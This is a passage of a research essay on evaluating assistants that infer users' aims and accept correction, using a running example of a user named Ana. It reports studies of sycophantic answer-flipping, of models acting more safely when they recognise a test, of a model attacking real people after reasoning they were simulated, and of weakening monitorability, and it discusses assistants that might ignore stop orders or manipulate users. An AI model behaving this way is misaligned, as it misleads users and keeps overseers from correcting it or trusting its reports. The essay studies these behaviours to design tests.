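Researchers can also plant false beliefs in real people. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (2026) reports a study in which 20 people played a version of the cooking game Overcooked. The researchers withheld key instructions, such as how to open a locked door, so that each player had two misconceptions. An assistant that had to identify these misconceptions found about 90% of them, but only about 56% of the misconceptions it reported were real. Players got an average of 1.90 useful tips and 1.64 useless ones per session. False beliefs suit this method because researchers can easily correct them afterwards. Planting an aim in somebody would be preference influence, which is one of the things a test should detect.

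Held-out choices are real decisions that the tester keeps back and asks the system to predict. They are easy to collect in large numbers, but a system can score well on them by predicting mistakes, which may include Ana's late nights. Choices made in unchanged circumstances also can't distinguish between reward functions that fit the same behaviour, so the most useful ones come after a change, such as new working hours. An estimate that predicts Ana's choices well might still predict her ratings badly. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people's preferences varied with whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

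The test closest to the definition of considered aims is whether a person endorses the assistant's estimate after reflecting independently. Ana would reflect with the assistant switched off, helped by someone who does not know what it has inferred. She would write down her aims, then see the assistant's estimate and say whether she endorses it.

Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, describe a procedure that testers could adapt. They ran group sessions on the risks of an AI application with a company, a team of AI researchers and a class of students. Participants first made short notes alone and picked the risk that seemed most important. Each then read their notes aloud without explaining them, while the others wrote down what they heard as faithfully as possible. Writing an answer down first keeps the listener's reactions from influencing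 it, and an interviewer who may only read a participant's words back has little room to steer them. Crafa and Scantamburlo moderated the sessions themselves, which would be a weakness if developers were testing their own product.

People may still endorse a statement because it sounds reasonable. A tester can estimate how often this happens by mixing in decoys, which are aims that the system inferred for other people. If participants endorse 70% of the statements inferred for them and 65% of the decoys, they are mostly endorsing statements that sound agreeable. Decoys don't help a tester detect whether an hour of reflection was too short, or whether Ana would have reached a different conclusion if she had started from another commitment.

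Asking a person again months later gives her time to find out how an aim she endorsed works in practice. If she endorsed early nights in March but had given them up as joyless by September, the September answer probably deserves more weight. But if she changed jobs in between, her new answer doesn't show that the old one was wrong. Living with a choice can also make people like it. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, most often when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. An assistant is likely to make many of its errors about weak preferences, and later approval could hide those errors.

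Each of these measures would pass some bad assistant, but they fail for different reasons, so disagreements between them are useful. If Ana's late nights contradict what she said on reflection, and she says the same thing six months later, "prefers sleep but gives in" looks like a better explanation than "prefers staying up". If her later answer instead matches what the assistant has been giving her, the tester should check whether the assistant influenced her.

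### AssistanceZero as a test with people

*AssistanceZero* is the most relevant test with people so far of an assistant that infers what its user wants and is corrected during use. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with simulated players. A neural network predicted the player's next moves and the house the player wanted, which the assistant couldn't see. A search then used those predictions to choose what to build. There were over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

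With simulated players, the assistant reduced the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 245 to 179 per house. It built about 26% of the house itself, and the share completed stayed at around 90%. A comparison assistant, trained to imitate a human helper, built about 3% of the house and saved the player only four actions.

Sixteen people then took part in the human study. Each had a different house and built it five times, once for practice and once under each of four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions because people build a house faster when they have built it before. They also didn't tell participants which assistant they had.

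| Helper | Helpfulness out of 5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

The gap between the two assistants is large enough to be convincing even with 16 participants. The evidence on correction is weaker. Participants praised how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, but the main results do not include how often it interpreted them correctly, or what it did when a correction was wrong.

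The study also left out reflection and influence. Every player could see the target house as a transparent blueprint, and the target never changed. If a player had decided halfway through that the house needed a porch, adding one would have counted as an error. Players had no considered aims to discover beyond the blueprint, and the assistant could not make the task easier by changing which house they wanted.

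The assistant could have had another reason to interfere with the player. In one comparison, the researchers trained an assistant by a different method and rewarded it only for the blocks it placed itself. They warned that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks instead. A later study could count how often an assistant obstructs the player's path or undoes correct work.

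No later study seems to take people through the whole loop, with independent reflection, correction during use and a check for influence.

### Refusals that the system thinks are wrong

If Ana refuses the lock on her videos and the assistant stops, it may be deferring to her, or her refusal may have changed its estimate of what she would want on reflection. We can tell these apart only when the assistant still estimates, after hearing her answer, that she would want the lock. A tester can test for this by giving the assistant a confident estimate that she would want it, having a simulated Ana refuse, and recording the assistant's action and its new estimate separately.

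The simulated Ana should also be wrong at a known rate. Because the tester chose her aims, the tester can make her refuse a set share of good locks and allow the same share of bad ones. If the assistant knows this rate, Bayes' rule gives the estimate it should reach.

| Confidence in the lock before she refuses | Her error rate | Correct confidence after one refusal | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
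| 80% | 10% | 31% | stop |
| 80% | 40% | 73% | stop |
| 98% | 10% | 84% | stop |
| 98% | 40% | 97% | stop |

An assistant that stops only when its confidence falls to 31% is following its own estimate instead of deferring. One that always stops but says each time that Ana was right is flattering her. An assistant also fails if it stops but remains 98% confident after a refusal from someone who is right nine times in ten, because it has learned nothing from the refusal. In the third row, a good assistant would stop at once, say that it still thinks the lock would help, and lower its confidence to 84%. Testers should also add up what Ana loses through her mistaken refusals, since those losses result from deferring to her.

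The most direct test of deference is a correction that carries no information about what the person wants. Suppose Ana restarts the videos at half past eleven, and "prefers staying up" and "prefers sleep but gives in" predict this equally well. Her action then gives the assistant no reason to change its estimate of what she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this holds for a standard inference robot however rational it assumes the person to be. If the assistant was confident that she wanted sleep and still lets the restart stand, it must be doing so for some reason other than that estimate.

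A tester should repeat the same refusals after a week, a month and a year of simulated evenings. If the assistant's deference lasts, it should stop at the same rate even as its confidence rises. The tester should also watch the nights after each refusal, because the assistant could stop when told and then propose the same lock again, ask her less often, or move the decision to a time when she isn't looking.

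Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, measured how models respond to disagreement. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or invented. In the baseline condition, the model answered once. In a second, the user then told the model it was wrong, whatever it had answered, and asked it to reconsider. In a third, the user only asked whether it was sure, and in a fourth, the user had it list reasons on both sides before answering again. The four conditions gave 4,800 judgments in total.

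When the user disagreed, the models changed their answer about 25% of the time. They went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%. If their first answers were as accurate as in the baseline, they changed about 32% of their right answers but only 15% of their wrong ones. The user had offered no evidence, so most of these changes look like sycophancy rather than learning. The size of the harm is uncertain because the published figures conflict. The changes imply a fall in accuracy of 13.3 percentage points, but Jittham reports an average fall of 6.3. All six models are also well behind current models.

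Just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers. A test of corrections needs to include this question as a comparison, or changes caused by the question alone will be counted as responses to the person's correction.

Jittham's models could only agree or disagree. They had no separate action to take, so none of them could comply while keeping its view. A test for Ana's assistant would separate complying from changing its view by letting Ana stop the lock and then asking the assistant how likely the lock was to have helped. The tester could ask another copy of the assistant the same question, with the same record, on behalf of a researcher instead of Ana. If the copy tells the researcher 84% and the assistant tells Ana 20%, the assistant is telling Ana what she wants to hear.

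### When the model recognises a test

All these tests rely on a system behaving in a test as it would in use. Current models often detect when they are being tested, and this can change what they do.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into taking shortcuts. It took them in 34% of runs. When one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. But if an assistant's deference responded in the same way, an ordinary test would make it look much safer than it was.

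Tests can also make models look worse than they do in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective raised its performance substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered its performance. A model's test performance may therefore depend more on its guess about what the tester wants than on whether it suspects a test.

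A simple check is to run the same refusal with no stated purpose, with a note that the test measures obedience, and with a note that it measures how well users sleep. If the assistant stops in 99% of cases under the obedience note and 80% under the sleep note, the 99% is a poor guide to how it will behave in Ana's home, where much of what it does is meant to help her sleep.

Correcting a result after the fact is harder. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody knows whether to adjust the audit's results up or down.

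Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this may stop working. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Monitors commonly rely on a system's actions, its written reasoning, or both. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. So a transcript in which the assistant never mentions a test is only weak evidence that it thought the situation was real.

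A bad result is more informative than a good one. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. By the same standard, if Ana's assistant ignores a stop order in a test, its belief that it was in a simulation should not excuse the failure.

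### A proposed trial of the whole arrangement

A test in ordinary use would avoid part of this problem and could measure reflection, deference and influence together. The design below is a proposal, not a completed study.

Volunteers who want help with their evenings would first keep a record of them for two weeks without an assistant. Each would then reflect in two sessions, a week apart and starting from different commitments, with an interviewer who has no connection to the developers. If someone reaches two different stable conclusions, there is no single aim for her assistant to find, so the trial should score it on whether it lets her choose between them.

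The trial would then randomly assign each person to a learning assistant or a frozen one for six months. Both assistants would obey the same stop orders and start from the same estimate, based on the two-week record, but only the learning assistant would keep updating that estimate.

Comparing the two groups alone could not distinguish better understanding from influence, so the trial would also run a "shadow" estimate for each person in the frozen group. A copy of the learning program would read that person's record and update itself, but its conclusions would not affect what her assistant did, so it could not influence her.

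At the end, everyone would spend two weeks without an assistant. Interviewers who don't know the assignments would then repeat the reflection and show each person several statements of inferred aims, including decoys. The main measure would be the share of people who endorse the main aim inferred for them. Some possible results are:

| Frozen estimate | Shadow estimate | Learning assistant's estimate | Likely explanation |
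|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 70% | more evidence improved the estimate |
| 60% | 61% | 70% | the gain came from interacting with people, through better questions or through influence |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | learning did not help |

In the second case, the reflections from before the trial would help to tell the explanations apart. If people's stated aims had moved towards whatever the assistant was serving, more than in the frozen group, influence would be the more likely explanation. If their stated aims had not changed and the estimate had moved towards them, the assistant had probably just asked good questions.

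The number of people needed depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual two-sided 5% level requires, in each group,

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise in endorsement from 60% to 70%, this gives about 356 people per group. Halving the gain to five points raises the number to about 1,470. Both figures count only people who finish the trial. In the study of moral judgements by Keswani and colleagues, only about 9% of participants finished and passed the attention checks. At that rate, the trial would need to recruit about 3,800 people per group to keep 356. Fewer sessions and better pay should reduce the losses, but a six-month trial will still lose people, and those who dislike their assistant may be the first to leave.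 The researchers should therefore try to interview people who drop out as well.

To test correction, the researchers would plant errors in the assistants' estimates for a random half of each group in the third month. For some people, they might set the estimated probability that a person likes documentaries to 98% when she doesn't. For others, they might remove a minor preference, such as quiet music after ten, from the list of things the assistant can consider, so that no evidence could restore it. They would record how long each person takes to object, whether the assistant stops at once, and whether the error comes back. The frozen group would show how much stop orders achieve without learning. Volunteers would agree in advance to occasional small errors without knowing when to expect them.

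Six months after the trial ends, new interviewers would ask about the same aims in a different order. Any gain that came mostly from habit should have faded by then, at least in people who no longer use an assistant.

The researchers should decide before they start which results would count against the arrangement. I would include these:

- The learning group's endorsement is no higher than the frozen group's. With 356 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points, so a result of zero would be strong evidence against a ten-point gain but not against a five-point one.
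- Endorsement of the decoys rises as much as endorsement of people's own statements.
- The gain disappears at the six-month follow-up.
- The learning assistant obeys fewer stop orders as it becomes more confident, or people object to planted errors less often as the months pass.
- People's aims move towards what the learning assistant offers, and the shadow estimate shows little of the gain.

Ignoring an order to stop should count against an assistant more than a small gain in endorsement counts for it. An assistant that is right for 70% of people but ignores the other 30% when they tell it to stop is worse than one that is right for 60% and always stops when told.

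The trial has its own limits, since evenings are low-stakes and volunteers who want help may be easier to help than other people. The assistant might also recognise a planted error as a test, although a few odd nights in six months of real use would be harder to identify as a test than a made-up scene.

### What a useful theorem would prove

No trial can cover every situation an assistant will meet, so a mathematical guarantee would be valuable. It would need to limit the damage from an incorrect model of how people choose, and show that the system still defers to people after learning and gains nothing by influencing them.

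Part of the limit on damage is easy to calculate. Suppose a wrong plan loses Ana at most *D* a night, she has a chance *q* each night of noticing and stopping it, and it then stays stopped. She will stop it after 1/*q* nights on average, so her expected loss is at most

*D* / *q*

With *D* at 20 and *q* at one in four, the limit is 80, no matter how badly the assistant misunderstands how she chooses. But the limit covers only one mistake at a time, leaves out what she loses by stopping good plans, and doesn't help with a plan she can't undo. For harms like these, a theorem would have to show that a small error in the choice model causes only a small loss. Skalse and Abate's results suggest that this is impossible without restricting how extreme a person's values can be.

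The calculation also assumes that the assistant obeys when she notices. A theorem about deference would have to establish this for every possible history *h* of evidence:

P(stops | she says stop, *h*) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a small number that doesn't grow with the assistant's confidence. An average over typical histories would not be enough, because the dangerous ones are those in which it has become sure of something false. The one-move correction of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac comes close, but a general theorem would also have to cover people who don't know which move means what.

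The last assumption is that *q* stays the same. If an assistant can make Ana less likely to notice a bad plan, by hiding it or by wearing down her attention, the limit rises. If her chance of noticing falls to one in a hundred, the limit is 2,000 instead of 80. So "no gain from influence" has to cover what she notices as well as what she wants. Two actions that give her the same evenings should earn the assistant the same score, even if one also makes her easier to please or less watchful. The assistant could still offer her the astronomy course, but her coming to like it would not raise the score.

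These requirements conflict, since openness to correction almost certainly makes a learning process riggable, as Armstrong and colleagues warned. A theorem would probably have to treat Ana's stop order as a command that always works, and limit how the system may use her later approval as evidence. No published result seems to prove all of this together. Even such a proof would apply to a trained model only if the model met its assumptions, and somebody would have to test whether it did.

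### Claims, tests and evidence

| Claim | Test | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A system can infer aims from imperfect behaviour | simulated people with planted aims and biases | works in small simulated worlds when the choice model is roughly right; can fail badly when it is wrong |
| The estimate matches a person's considered aims | endorsement after independent reflection, with decoys, and again months later | weak; people often approve of inaccurate descriptions |
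| People can correct the system during use | real users with known goals, and planted errors | promising: 16 people building houses, with fixed goals they could see |
| Deference survives growing confidence | stop orders against increasingly confident estimates | theory predicts failure if deference rests on uncertainty; there seems to be no direct test with people |
| The system can comply without flattering | separate records of its action and its view | six older models often gave up right answers; the study did not separate action from view |
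| The system gains nothing by changing people | learning, frozen and shadow estimates compared | models trained on simulated users' approval learned to manipulate them; the effect on real people's aims is unclear |
| Test results carry over to real use | the same scene with different stated purposes | doubtful; recognising a test, or guessing its purpose, can shift results in either direction |
| The whole arrangement serves people better than a frozen assistant | the proposed trial | apparently none |
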